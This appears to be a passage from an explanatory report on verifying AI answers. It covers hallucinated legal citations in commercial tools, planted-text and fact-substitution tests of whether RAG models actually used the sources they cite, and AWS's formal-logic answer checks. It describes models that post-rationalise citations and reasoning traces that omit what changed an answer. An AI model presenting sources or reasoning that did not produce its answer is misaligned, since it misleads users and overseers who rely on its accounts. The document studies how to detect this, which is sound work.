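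The shop can estimate its own r from the reruns it already has, instead of borrowing one from an experiment with exam questions. About 14 of the 17 refusals with the complaint history in the file depended on the complaints. If only 5 of the 17 traces mention them, the acknowledgement rate is at most about 5 in 14, or 36%. Twenty runs give only a rough figure, and a person should read the traces, since automated judges disagree so much. If the shop has summaries instead of raw traces, the rate will reflect the summariser's omissions as well as the model's. The shop will also need to measure the rate again whenever the model changes, as the drop from Sol to Astra shows.

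A trace that does mention the complaints is much more useful to the shop, because an engineer can then remove the complaints and run the request again to see whether the answer changes.

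## Legal research tools: whether cited sources exist and support the claim

A reasoning trace can omit what changed an answer, and readers can't look up what is missing. A citation is easier to check because it should lead to a document outside the model. Citation correctness means that the cited source exists and supports the statement, whether or not the model relied on it. Legal research is a good field for studying citation correctness because lawyers need a source for nearly every statement about the law and answer to a court for what they file.

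### How an answer gets its citations

Most legal research tools use retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. The system searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to the question. It may match keywords or compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. With embeddings, it can find a passage about "dismissal" for a question about "being fired". The system then adds the best matches to the prompt, and the model writes its answer.

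The model can add citations as it writes, marking each sentence with the passage that supports it. Alternatively, it can write the whole answer first, and a second pass then looks for a source for each statement.

Researchers score the result with two measures. Citation precision is the share of the answer's citations that are correct. Citation recall is the share of the needed citations that the answer includes. Suppose the shop's agent tells a customer four things about returns, each supported by one clause in the policy.

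| Claim in the answer | Clause cited | Clause that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Refunds are guaranteed up to day 30 | 2 | 2 |
| Staff decide between day 31 and day 45 | 3 | 3 |
| The customer must show a receipt | 7 | 5 |
| The money goes back to the original card | None | 6 |

The agent gave three citations and two are correct, so precision is 2/3, or 0.67. It should have given four, so recall is 2/4, or 0.50. The usual combined score is the harmonic mean, 2 × 0.67 × 0.50 / (0.67 + 0.50), or about 0.57. If the agent dropped the citation to clause 7, its precision would rise to 1, but half of its claims would still have no source. All four claims are true in either case, so neither precision nor recall measures whether the answer is right.

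*Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) compared the two ways of adding citations on four datasets, mostly with one small model, Llama 3.1 8B. The table shows the most elaborate version of each method. Coverage is meant to measure how many of the expected citations appear in the response.

| Dataset | Combined score: citing while writing | Combined score: citing afterwards | Coverage: citing while writing | Coverage: citing afterwards |
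|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALCE (general questions) | 21% | 42% | 37% | 75% |
| LongBench-Cite (long documents) | 12% | 12% | 65% | 78% |
| REASONS (scientific papers) | 27% | 26% | 97% | 99% |
| FEVER (checking factual claims) | 94% | 77% | 27% | 74% |

The trade-off is clearest on FEVER. When the model cited while writing, every citation it gave was correct, but coverage was only 27%. Citing afterwards gave much higher coverage but more mistakes. On ALCE, however, citing afterwards did better on both measures, so the trade-off doesn't always hold. The coverage figures are also hard to interpret, because the paper defines coverage and recall in almost the same words, yet reports 27% coverage and 88% recall in the same FEVER test.

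For high-stakes work, Saxena and colleagues recommend adding citations after the answer is written. They recommend citing while writing where precision matters most. Their human reviewers found every claim properly supported in 78% of the answers with citations added afterwards, against 69% of those with citations added during writing. But they also found citations that were invented or came from outside the reference collection in 37% of the first group and 41% of the second, which is too many for high-stakes work. Better retrieval often mattered more than when the citations were added. Adding it to the basic version of citing while writing raised the combined score on FEVER from 27% to 77%.

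### The Stanford study

By 2023, the two companies that dominate American legal research were marketing RAG as a way to eliminate invented cases. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, said it avoided hallucinations by relying on Westlaw's trusted content. Magesh, Surani and colleagues tested these claims in *Hallucination-Free?* (2025). They ran their questions between March and May 2024, so the results describe early versions of the products.

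The researchers wrote or collected 202 questions and registered them publicly before the tests, so that nobody could suspect them of picking questions the tools got wrong. Eighty were general research questions, including some from bar exam practice papers, and 70 had answers that depended on the place or time, such as whether a precedent still stood. Another 30 were about simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion. The last 22 contained a false premise. One of these was a request for a case in which a pedestrian was guilty of theft for absorbing sunlight that would otherwise have reached solar panels.

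Lexis+ AI and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research searched large databases of cases and statutes. Ask Practical Law AI, also from Thomson Reuters, searched only articles by the company's own lawyers. Magesh and colleagues also tested GPT-4 without retrieval.

People with legal training graded every answer by hand. They first decided whether it was correct, incorrect or a refusal. If it was correct, they then checked its sources. For example, a tool might correctly answer that the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage:

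- If it cites *Obergefell v. Hodges*, which established that right, the answer is grounded.
- If it cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, a real case about police questioning, the answer is misgrounded.
- If it cites nothing, the answer is ungrounded.

The study counts an answer as hallucinated if it is incorrect or misgrounded. Refusals and ungrounded answers count as incomplete, and only correct, grounded answers count as accurate. Another grader, using only the written rules, agreed with the original grades on 85.4% of a sample of 48 answers.

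| Product (2024 version) | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, as a share of complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% |

All three products hallucinated less often than GPT-4, but the last column, calculated from the other figures, shows that the hallucination rate alone can be misleading. Ask Practical Law AI had a rate similar to that of Lexis+ AI only because it so often failed to give a complete answer. When it did give one, the answer was wrong or misgrounded nearly half the time. Westlaw's tool wrote the longest answers, averaging 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI, and longer answers have more chances to contain an error. The questions were deliberately difficult, so these rates don't show how often the tools failed in ordinary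 legal work.

Many of the errors came with links to real cases, so a program that only tests whether links work would have missed them. Westlaw's tool cited the Supreme Court's decision in *Robers v. United States* for the rule that a lender who receives the collateral has got back part of the loan money, but the Court had held the opposite. Lexis+ AI described a rule about searching cars as good law and cited the case that had overruled it. When asked about notable opinions by Luther A. Wilgarten, a judge who never existed, Lexis+ AI offered a real but obscure case by another judge.

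The products failed for different reasons. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of the hallucinations from Lexis+ AI but only 20% of those from Westlaw's tool. Westlaw's tool often found suitable documents but misread them, and such reasoning errors contributed to 61% of its hallucinations. In one case, it presented a company's announcement of its own policy as the court's view.

Magesh and colleagues also found a possible drawback of adding citations after an answer is written. Westlaw's tool sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. They suspect that the tool wrote the statement first and then looked for citations, leaving out any case that Westlaw's database flags as bad law. If so, the filter meant to prevent citations to bad law also removed the citation that would have led a lawyer to the mistake.

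### The vendors' replies and newer tests

Both companies disputed the findings. Thomson Reuters said that its internal tests showed a lower rate, according to LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026), but the companies have not published data that would let outsiders check. Thomson Reuters turned down three requests for access to the Westlaw tool before the first version of the study came out, and granted access afterwards. LexisNexis released a new version of its product and promised "not perfection, but that all linked legal citations are hallucination-free", which a link to a real case would satisfy even if the case contradicted the answer.

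The companies can fairly object that their products have changed since 2024. Newer independent tests exist, but none repeats the Stanford study on the current products. Vals AI's *VLAIR* (October 2025) compared three smaller legal products and ChatGPT with practising lawyers on 200 research questions. The AI products scored 74% to 78% overall and the lawyers 69%. The legal products scored an average of six points higher than ChatGPT on the quality of their sources. Scores fell by an average of 14 points when a question involved the law of more than one jurisdiction.

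These results may make the industry's tools look better than they are, because Vals AI lets vendors withdraw before publication. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* notes that the market leaders were all missing, and Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that at least one major vendor took part and then kept its results private.

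The most recent independent figures for Westlaw and Lexis appear to be in *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026). This study, also from Stanford, tested the two companies' tools for comparing the laws of all fifty states. It used 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance, such as whether a state can deduct overpaid food stamps from somebody's unemployment benefit. The correct answers came from a survey by lawyers at the US Department of Labor.

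Westlaw AI was right 58% of the time and Lexis+ AI 64%. Answering yes to every question would have scored 50%. Westlaw's tool answered yes to most questions. It found 91% of the laws in the survey, but half of its yes answers were wrong. For Alaska, for instance, it cited real provisions to support its answer about food stamps, but they don't authorise the deduction. Lexis+ AI more often missed laws that existed, finding only 29% of them. It also changed 12 of 24 answers when the researchers asked about three states at a time instead of all fifty.

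STARA, a research tool that some of the same researchers had helped build, scored 83%. They checked its apparent errors against the statutes and found that in 135 cases STARA was right and the government's lawyers had missed a law, which raised its score to 92%. They did not check the commercial tools' errors as thoroughly, so STARA's 92% can't be fairly compared with their 58% and 64%. A partial check suggests a full one would have raised Westlaw's score little, since only 5 of 47 apparent errors turned out to be correct. Westlaw's tool also accepted only 300 characters per question, so the researchers had to leave out background that they gave the other systems.

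*From Process to Evidence* (2026) describes each study of legal AI as a snapshot of particular tools on particular tasks, and says the products change faster than new studies appear. A law firm choosing a tool today would probably learn more from grading the tool's answers to fifty of the firm's own past questions than from reading these studies.

### When nobody checks

In 2025, Deloitte Australia gave the Australian government a report that contained invented references, and later repaid part of its fee. The errors were embarrassing partly because anyone could have found them by searching for the titles.

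The errors in a brief filed in the Sixth Circuit case *United States v. Farris* (2026) were harder to spot. Steven Howe, a lawyer for 40 years, represented a man appealing his drug trafficking sentence. A member of Howe's staff uploaded court documents to Westlaw's CoCounsel, which drafted the brief. Howe worked on the draft for six hours and filed it without properly checking the citations. The judges first became suspicious because the file was still called "CoCounsel Skill Results".

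Every authority in the three passages the court examined was real, but none contained the words the brief quoted. The brief also claimed that in *United States v. Washington* the court had reversed a longer sentence on similar facts, when the court had upheld that sentence. The judges wrote that citing real authorities did not absolve Howe. They refused to pay Howe for the appeal, referred the matter for possible discipline and ordered a new lawyer for the client. The appeal had to start again with new briefs.

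Such cases are becoming more common. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a public tracker that has counted 2,203 court matters with AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026. Newer models have reduced these errors, but not steadily. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) tested eight generations of ChatGPT on the same 92 requests for legal documents. About 25% of the case citations from early models did not exist or had the wrong case name. This fell to 1.23% with a 2024 version of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1 in late 2025. At that rate, a brief with 20 citations has about a 74% chance of containing at least one bad citation (1 − 0.9343²⁰), if the errors are independent. Models released since then may do better.

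### What software can catch

Liu and colleagues also tested whether AI agents could do the checking. They took excerpts from briefs filed before 2022, inserted five kinds of errors and added 300 case summaries written by language models. The agents could search the web and CourtListener, a free database of American court opinions.

The agent built on GPT-5 found 84% of the errors. It caught most of the non-existent cases and wrong case names, and 95% of the altered quotations, even though the researchers had changed only a word or two in each quotation. It found only 53% of the wrong page numbers, largely because free copies of court opinions often lack the official page numbers.

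However, about six in ten of its warnings were false alarms. Claude Code with Opus 4.8, a production agent, was right in 76% of its warnings but found only 63% of the errors. About a quarter of the citations in the test were faulty. Errors would be rarer in a carefully written brief, so a larger share of the warnings would be false.

Some false alarms came from gaps in CourtListener's database. The test included 132 genuine citations that its lookup could not find. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 66% of them as errors and GPT-5 flagged 25%, after looking for other evidence. A missing record therefore warrants further checking, since it does not prove that a case is invented.

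The GPT-5 agent also caught 83% of misrepresented holdings (a holding is what the court decided, not what it mentioned along the way). This is weak evidence that software can do the specialist's job too, because a high catch rate was easy to get on this test. Of the 300 summaries written by language models, 258 were wrong, so a checker that rejected all 300 would have caught every error in that part of the test.

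| Error | What software can do | What a specialist still has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| The source doesn't exist | Look up the citation | Whether a missing record is only a gap in the database |
| The quotation is wrong | Search the source for the exact words | Whether a correct quotation is out of context |
| A later case overruled the source | Look for a warning flag in a commercial database | Whether the overruled point is the one the answer relies on |
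| The source is from the wrong jurisdiction | Compare the court with the place in the question | Whether that court's decisions bind or merely persuade there |
| The answer misreads the holding | Ask a second model to compare the two texts | Which statements were the court's decision |

The errors in the last three rows are harder to detect because the cited document may not contain the information that shows the citation is wrong. For example, a 1995 court opinion can't mention that another court overruled it in 2004. Magesh and colleagues graded by hand partly for this reason and partly because models could not reliably separate a holding from the rest of an opinion, although that judgement was about 2024 models. Westlaw's red flag shows only that a case is no longer good law on at least one point, so somebody who knows the area has to work out which points are affected. *Legal LLM Hallucination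 Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that evaluators should check whether the source justifies each important claim for the jurisdiction, date and court in question.

The same problem can arise outside law. If the shop changed its refund policy in March and the agent cites the January version, the link works, the quotation is exact and the clause supports the claim, but the policy is out of date. Software can catch this if the shop records when each version was in force. If the shop has different policies for online and in-store orders, someone may have to decide which one covers an order placed online and collected in person.

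### Repairing citations automatically

Software can also replace a bad citation. *CiteFix* (Maheshwari, Tenneti and Nakkiran, 2025) describes a method that compares each citation in a finished answer with the documents the system retrieved, and corrects citations that don't fit. It makes the comparison by matching keywords and meaning or by using a small language model. The corrections improved the system's accuracy by a relative 15.46%. The paper mentions industry studies that put the citation accuracy of popular AI search engines at about 74%. The same relative gain would raise that to about 85%.

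Choosing the right source is difficult even for people. Choi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *CiteGuard*, built an agent that searches for the paper a scientific passage should cite. It matched the human author's choice up to 68.1% of the time, compared with 69.2% for people. Some of the mismatches were valid alternatives.

In the example of the four claims, a repair tool could replace clause 7 with clause 5, which would raise precision to 1 and recall to 0.75. But if the policy didn't require a receipt, the claim that it does would be false, and a tool that always picks the closest match might cite a clause about proof of purchase for repairs. The answer would then look better supported, with a source that the model may never have used. A repair tool should therefore be able to delete a claim or send it to a person when it finds no supporting source.

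## Planted-text experiments: whether the model used the source it cites

A citation can be correct and still mislead readers about where the answer came from. Suppose a customer asks the shop's agent how long refunds are guaranteed, and the agent answers "30 days" and cites clause 2, which gives the same period. Many shops have a 30-day policy, and the model's training data probably included many such policies. The model may have produced "30 days" from its training and then cited the clause because it matched.

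The customer wouldn't notice any difference until the shop shortened the period to 21 days. An agent that relied on the clause would then change its answer, but one that relied on memory might still give 30 days as the answer while citing a clause that contradicts it.

In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2025) call a citation faithful if the model retrieved the document, the document supports the claim, and the document causally influenced the claim. Tests of citation correctness leave out causal influence. A model post-rationalises when it produces an answer first and attaches a source afterwards. In the paper's example, a user asks for the capital of Germany, and one retrieved document states that it is Berlin. The model could take the answer from that document, or it could already have the answer and cite the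 document because it matches. The reader would see the same sentence and citation either way.

### Planting a few words

Wallat and colleagues therefore devised a test. They take a statement from a cited answer, copy a few of its words into a passage the model didn't cite for it, and ask the question again. If the model now cites the altered passage, they treat this as a sign of post-rationalisation.

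The researchers used Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that the company Cohere trained to answer from documents. They gave it real questions, each with five Wikipedia passages. When asked who played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*, the model answered Carl Weathers and cited two passages. The researchers then added the words "Carl Weathers" to the end of a passage about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address. The model gave the same answer and cited the Nixon passage as well as the original two.

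| Where the words went | Tests | Reruns that repeated the statement | Reruns that cited the altered passage | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A passage from an unrelated question | 1,344 | 936 | 116 | 12% |
| A relevant passage the model hadn't cited | 702 | 476 | 273 | 57% |
| A passage the model had cited for something else | 829 | 525 | 290 | 55% |

The paper's summary, that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness, overstates the result. The rate excludes reruns in which the statement changed, and including them lowers it to 39% (273 of 702). Command R+ also cited about three documents per statement on average, so an altered passage could gain a citation without any other passage losing one, as happened with Nixon. The 57% measures how often planted words attracted a citation in the most favourable condition, not how many of the model's ordinary citations are unfaithful.

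Wallat and colleagues also checked whether the altered passages happened to support the statement. Given only the altered passage, the model reproduced the statement in 14% to 21% of cases, compared with roughly 30% to 40% when given only the originally cited documents. The researchers had expected a much larger gap. Most of the altered passages probably couldn't support the answer, but the smaller gap makes this check less conclusive.

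### The missing control

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open-weight model with about 7 billion parameters. They required exactly one citation per sentence, so the model could cite a different passage only by replacing the original citation. From each cited sentence, a program took the four consecutive words with the most characters and added them to the end of another passage.

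In one case the question was who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. The model answered Heath Ledger and cited passage 1, from Ledger's Wikipedia article. Passage 4 summarised the plot of an episode of a Batman cartoon and mentioned neither Ledger nor the film. Khan and Bhuyan added "Heath Ledger plays the" to passage 4 and ran the question again. The model gave the same answer but cited passage 4, although passage 1 was still available.

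They also added a control that the original study lacked. A model may cite a passage in the second run for reasons unrelated to the planted words, so they subtract the rate at which it would have done so anyway:

Attr = P(cite | planted) − P(cite | control)

The control is the same set of passages without the planted words. In the main version of the test, Khan and Bhuyan added four words to a passage that the model's original answer didn't cite. The control rate has to be zero here, because deleting those words restores the original prompt, and the model, set to always choose its most likely next word, gives its original answer again. In another version, they replaced an uncited passage with one from a different question. Deleting the planted words then doesn't restore the original prompt, so they had to measure the control rate. Without planted words, the models cited the foreign passage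 in only 17 of 7,625 cases.

The main version gave these results for the Qwen model:

| Dataset | Citations that moved | Attr | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| NQ (search questions, Wikipedia) | 52 of 371 | 14.0% | 10.4–17.8% |
| QAMPARI (questions with many answers, Wikipedia) | 29 of 319 | 9.1% | 6.2–12.0% |
| HAGRID (information-seeking questions, Wikipedia) | 64 of 433 | 14.8% | 11.8–18.2% |
| RAGTruth (web pages) | 25 of 864 | 2.9% | 1.8–3.9% |

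Khan and Bhuyan summarise the Wikipedia results as roughly one citation in seven. Across all three datasets, the figure is 145 of 1,123, or about one in eight. The much lower rate on RAGTruth could be due to its web text or its longer answers. A supplier that quotes a single rate for its model should therefore name the documents it tested the model on.

The control matters most in a third version of the test, where researchers plant the words in a passage the answer already cites for a different sentence. For example, the model might write that Ledger played the Joker, citing passage 1, and that the film came out in 2008, citing passage 3. The researchers plant words from the first sentence in passage 3, rerun the question, and check whether the new answer cites passage 3 anywhere. It very probably does, because the model still needs a source for the sentence about 2008.

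Counted this way, the planted passage received a citation in 79% to 90% of cases, depending on the dataset. These rates don't by themselves show post-rationalisation, because the control rate was 100%: the researchers had picked only passages that the answer already cited. Subtracting the control rate gives an Attr between −10 and −21 percentage points, so adding the words made a citation somewhat less likely. When Khan and Bhuyan counted only citations for the sentence that supplied the words, Attr was between 10.6 and 19.7 points. Wallat and colleagues had also looked at citations for the specific statement, so this problem doesn't explain their 55%.

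### Rewarding correct answers

Companies increasingly use search agents trained with reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards. The model attempts many questions, a program compares its final answers with the correct ones, and training reinforces whatever led to a match. Training a model to find correct answers in documents might also make it better at citing those documents.

Khan and Bhuyan tested three such agents, all trained from the same Qwen model, and found no improvement. Across the four datasets, Search-R1 differed from the original model by −1.2 to +4.3 percentage points and ReSearch by −1.6 to +0.8, but none of these differences were statistically significant. R-Search was slightly worse on all four datasets, but only the increase on RAGTruth, from 2.9% to 5.9%, was significant.

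This is probably because the reward doesn't depend on the citations. An agent that answers "Heath Ledger" and cites the cartoon gets the same reward as one that cites Ledger's article, so training doesn't correct the citation.

The study could reliably detect a change of about seven points, which would have halved the rate on NQ, so it could have missed a smaller but still useful improvement. Khan and Bhuyan also gave every model the same five passages and didn't let the agents search. This made the comparison fair, but it didn't test the agents on the task they were trained for. Search-R1 declined to answer 42% of the NQ questions, compared with 30% for the original model.

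They suggest adding the test to training and penalizing the model whenever it cites a passage because of the planted words. This might help, but the model could also learn something narrower, such as ignoring stray words at the end of a passage, and still choose its other citations by matching words.

### From a 7-billion-parameter model to current products

Qwen2.5-7B dates from 2024 and is very small by current standards, so its 14% is not an estimate for the products companies buy today. Command R+, which is fifteen times larger, showed the same weakness, but it is also old, and the two studies counted citations differently.

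In *CITECHOICE*, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) tested a more recent model, GPT-5.4, as a search agent. They found pairs of web pages that supported the same fact and rewrote one page of each pair in two versions with the same facts, one in plain paragraphs and one with headings and lists. Everything else the model had read stayed the same. The model cited the structured version about 0.5 more times per answer than the plain one (95% range 0.20 to 0.84). It was unclear whether structure also affected the chance of the page being cited at all. So a page's presentation still influences citations in a much stronger model, but this experiment doesn't test whether the model used the pages it cited.

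Selvam and Ghosh also show why a company can't assume a control rate of zero. When they generated answers again from identical inputs, 15% of the decisions about whether to cite a page changed. Khan and Bhuyan avoided this by removing randomness from their models, but customers can't do that with many hosted models. If a company planted words in 100 answers and 14 citations changed, it would need reruns with unchanged inputs to tell whether the planted words had caused any of the changes.

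### What a moved citation shows

If planting four words changes which source the model cites, the citation is clearly sensitive to wording. This doesn't show that the model never used the source it cited originally.

Suppose the model took the name from Ledger's article and then chose a citation by looking for a passage with similar words. It would have correctly cited the article in the first run and wrongly cited the cartoon in the second, even though it used the article both times. A model that answered from memory might also keep citing Ledger's article because it is still the better match, and the test would wrongly count this as a success.

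Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that the model may instead have been clumsily following their prompt, which told it to answer using only the passages. After the change, passage 4 did contain the words "Heath Ledger plays the". Khan and Bhuyan didn't check by hand how many of the moved citations fit this explanation.

There is also some direct evidence that models usually use the documents they receive. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) used classifiers to judge whether an answer came from memory or from the supplied text. When either source would have been enough, the classifiers attributed 87.1% of answers to the text.

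The planted-text experiments show that a citation is poor evidence of where an answer came from. If the model would have cited any passage that contained the right words, an auditor can't infer from the citation that the cited passage produced the answer, even when it did.

### Inside the model

*How Do LLMs Cite?* (Van Dort and Heuss, 2026), a study of a model's internal workings, supports the idea that answering and citing are partly separate. Van Dort and Heuss asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct simple questions, such as the capital of Uganda, and supplied one document each time. The document contained the answer in one run ("Kampala is the capital of Uganda") and was irrelevant in the other. They then copied internal activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text, from one run into the other. After each copy, they measured whether the model became more likely to open a citation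 bracket or to end the sentence.

The decision to cite depended heavily on whether the same name appeared in both the document and the question. Early layers marked "Uganda" in the question as a name that also occurred in the document. Many components in the middle layers then added to this signal or blocked it, and later components turned it into a citation. The model's internal representation of the answer, "Kampala", was not among the strongest influences.

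Van Dort and Heuss also changed the citations without changing the answers much. When they amplified by 20% the components involved in citing, the model added more than 90% of the citations it had previously missed, and its answers were almost as accurate as before.

This might help to explain the Ledger example. The cartoon passage already contained "Batman" and "the Joker", which both appear in the question, and the planted words added the one name it lacked. But van Dort and Heuss studied a single small model, mostly with one document at a time. They also didn't trace how the model produced its answers, so they couldn't tell how far the two processes overlap.

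### Changing the fact

Another way to test whether a model used its sources is to change their contents. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) took a date or other number that appeared in both the answer and the passages, replaced it with a false one in every passage, and asked the question again. A model that reports the false number must have used the passages, while one that repeats the original number probably relied on memory, since the passages no longer contain it.

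For instance, after the change, the passages dated the first iPhone to 1967, and the model wrote that Apple released it on June 29, 1967. The date is wrong, but it matches the passages. When the passages dated the beginning of the Seljuk Empire to 1866, the model still wrote that the empire began in 1037, but it cited two of those passages.

Qwen2.5-7B answered from memory in 8.2% of the cases that Abbas and colleagues could classify. The rate was 13.3% for the 14-billion-parameter version and 15.7% for Llama-3.1-8B. In the four largest of the six models they tested, 89% to 100% of the answers from memory carried a citation, about the same as for answers from the passages. The rate of answering from memory generally rose with size within the Qwen family, which is a reason for concern about larger models, but the study tested no model larger than 14 billion parameters.

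These rates depend on the size of the change. Rejecting an implausible date, such as 1967 for the iPhone, is arguably good judgement. When Abbas and colleagues moved dates by only two to five years, the rate fell to 4.6% for the 7-billion-parameter model and 8.5% for the 14-billion-parameter one. The larger model sometimes reported the false date but objected to it, for example by noting that 2029 seemed rather late for the last season of *Jersey Shore*. An early version of the experiment left passage titles unchanged, so a model could read the original year in a title such as "2016 Summer Olympics". Correcting this cut the 7-billion-parameter model's rate from 18.7% to 8.2%.

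A model can have an answer in memory and still use the source. Without any passages, Qwen2.5-7B could produce the original number in 220 of the cases. When given the altered passages, it followed them in 191 of those 220 cases (87%), about the same share as in the study with classifiers.

Abbas and colleagues also tried programs that check whether a passage supports a claim, and these did no better than chance at identifying answers the model gave from memory. The cited passages contradicted those answers, so the programs should have caught the errors, as a person comparing 1037 with 1866 would have. Abbas and colleagues argue that such a check must fail because a model answering from memory picks a passage that agrees with its answer, which is true in normal use but was not the case here.

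The shop could use this test on the refund its agent refused on day 34. If an engineer changes the guaranteed period in the policy from 30 days to 40 and the agent then grants the refund, the refund clause influenced the decision. But the result wouldn't explain why the agent refused under the real policy, which allowed either outcome.

### Removing a document

A more common method is to remove one document at a time and measure how much the answer changes. Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, applied it to contested yes-or-no questions, such as whether nuclear power counts as renewable, each with about nine documents that disagreed. The influence of document d on question q, given the full set D, is

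influence(d) = | P(Yes | q, D without d) − P(Yes | q, D) |

If the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.70 with all the documents and 0.55 without the third, the third document has an influence of 0.15.

Naphade then asked Llama-3.1-70B which document's removal would change its decision most. On 200 questions, it named the right document 26% of the time, compared with about 11% for guessing. That is not nearly accurate enough for an auditor to rely on. The task may have been harder than it sounds, because evidence reversed this model's answer on only about 12% of questions in the wider dataset. On many questions, even the most influential document may have had little effect.

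Many commercial services don't reveal the probabilities that this formula needs. Faizan and Alharthi (2026), in *ProvenAI*, use a substitute based only on the text of the output:

influence = 0.8 × (change in the answer's words) + 0.2 × (change in its citations)

Each change is the share of words or citations that appear in only one of the two answers. Suppose the shop removes one clause, and the old and new answers use 25 different words between them and share 15. The change in words is 10/25, or 0.4. If the old answer cited clauses 2 and 3 and the new one cites only clause 3, the change in citations is 1/2, or 0.5. The influence is 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.42. A harmless rewording also counts as influence under this formula.

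In one example, the model correctly answered that the directors Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. One source it cited had only a weak influence, while seven that it didn't cite changed the output. This result is less striking because the system normally calls a document influential if it scores at or above the median for that question, so at least half of the ten documents will usually pass, however little they affect the output.

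Removal has a more basic weakness, the problem of backup causes from the refund example. If two help articles both give the 30-day period, removing either one changes nothing, even if the agent relied on it. The same happens if the model can supply the period from memory. Abbas and colleagues found that removing single passages was a weak way to separate answers based on the passages from answers based on memory. It scored between 0.54 and 0.67, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

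### What a company could afford to run

All these tests require only extra runs on a sample of past answers. The run counts in the table are for ten passages per answer and include the original run.

| Test | Result that casts doubt on the citation | Main weakness | Runs per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant words in an uncited passage | The citation moves there | The model may have used the original source anyway | 2 |
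| Remove each passage in turn | The answer survives without the cited passage | Another passage may contain the same fact | 11 |
| Change the fact in every passage | The answer keeps the old fact | The answer must contain a fact that software can replace | 2 |

For most companies, changing the fact is probably the best choice, since it most directly tests whether the agent used its sources. It works best for short factual answers. Abbas and colleagues found a replaceable number in about 70% of answers on one dataset, but in only 16% to 22% on two others, where the answers were long explanations and lists.

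The shop could take 100 past answers that contain a number and a citation, and replay each one with the passages the agent originally retrieved. This is possible only if the action log stored the text of those passages, not just links to them. An engineer would run each answer three times unchanged, then three times with the number changed slightly, such as from 30 days to 27, in every passage and heading where it appears. The engineer should use a test copy of the system so that no customer receives the false policy.

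That makes 600 runs, or $30 if each costs five cents. Removing each of ten passages, with the same three repeats, would take 3,300 runs and cost $165. Both are affordable for a sample, and the staff time to check the edits may well cost more than the runs. The shop could therefore remove passages only for disputed answers that draw on several sources.

If 8 of the 100 answers kept the old number, the true rate would probably lie between 4% and 15%. That range is narrow enough to show that the problem exists, but not to compare two similar models. If the shop checked the 8 answers and found that most were about the refund period, it could have code, rather than the agent, insert the period from the current policy.

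## Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock: testing answers against written rules

A shop that keeps its refund period in code can also use code to test the agent's decisions against the policy. The simplest rule-based validation tests only whether an output has the right form. Suppose the shop's agent must record each decision in four fields.

| Field | Rule |
|---|---|
| Order number | Required, and the order must exist |
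| Decision | "refund", "refuse" or "refer to staff" |
| Days since purchase | A whole number that matches the order date |
| Amount | No more than the customer paid |

A few lines of ordinary code can test all four rules, and will always give the same result for the same record. Most of the checks in Ahn and Kim's briefing system worked this way. But such code can't test the message the customer receives. If the agent writes "I'm afraid you've missed the return window", a program has to identify the claim in the sentence before it can compare it with the policy.

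Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, sells a product called Automated Reasoning checks. The product is part of Bedrock, the AWS service for running language models, and has been generally available since August 2025. It translates both a written policy and the model's answer into formal logic, then tests the answer against the policy.

### Turning the policy into logic

A company starts by uploading a document, such as its returns policy. Language models extract variables and rules from it. Each variable has a name, a type (such as a whole number, or true or false) and a description in plain English. The rules connect the variables, usually in if-then form. The shop's refund policy needs two variables and two rules:

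```
(=> (<= daysSincePurchase 30) refundGranted)
(=> (> daysSincePurchase 45) (not refundGranted))
```

The symbol `=>` means "implies". The first rule requires a refund up to day 30, and the second forbids one after day 45. Neither applies to days 31 to 45, which the policy leaves to discretion.

The descriptions matter because the models use them to match a customer's words to the variables. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* gives the example of an employee who mentions working somewhere for two years. If the variable's description is only "How long the employee has worked", the models may not convert two years to 24 months. The shop's description should specify whether the days run from purchase or from delivery.

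People then review the rules. A "fidelity report" links each rule to the sentences that support it and scores how fully and accurately the rules represent the document. Reviewers can also run test cases, including some that the software generates from the rules. If the models had turned "up to day 30" into "before day 30", a test could show that the rules allow a refusal on day 30, and the reviewer could correct the mistake.

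### Testing an answer

When the agent answers a customer, several language models independently translate the question and answer into the policy's variables. They separate the premises, which are assumed to be true, from the claims that are supposed to follow from them. In "You bought this 50 days ago, so we can't refund it", the premise is `daysSincePurchase = 50` and the claim is `not refundGranted`.

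*A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, a research paper by An, Bayless and colleagues on the AWS team, describes the design. Each translation gets a confidence score, the share of the models whose translations support it. If two of three models read the message as a refusal and the third reads it as a refund, the refusal scores 2/3 and the refund 1/3. By default, all three models have to agree.

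An SMT solver then tests the claim. This program checks whether a set of logical and arithmetical statements can all be true at once. To test the refusal on day 50, it combines the rules and the premise with the opposite claim, that the shop grants a refund. These can't all be true, because the second rule excludes refunds after day 45, so the refusal follows from the policy.

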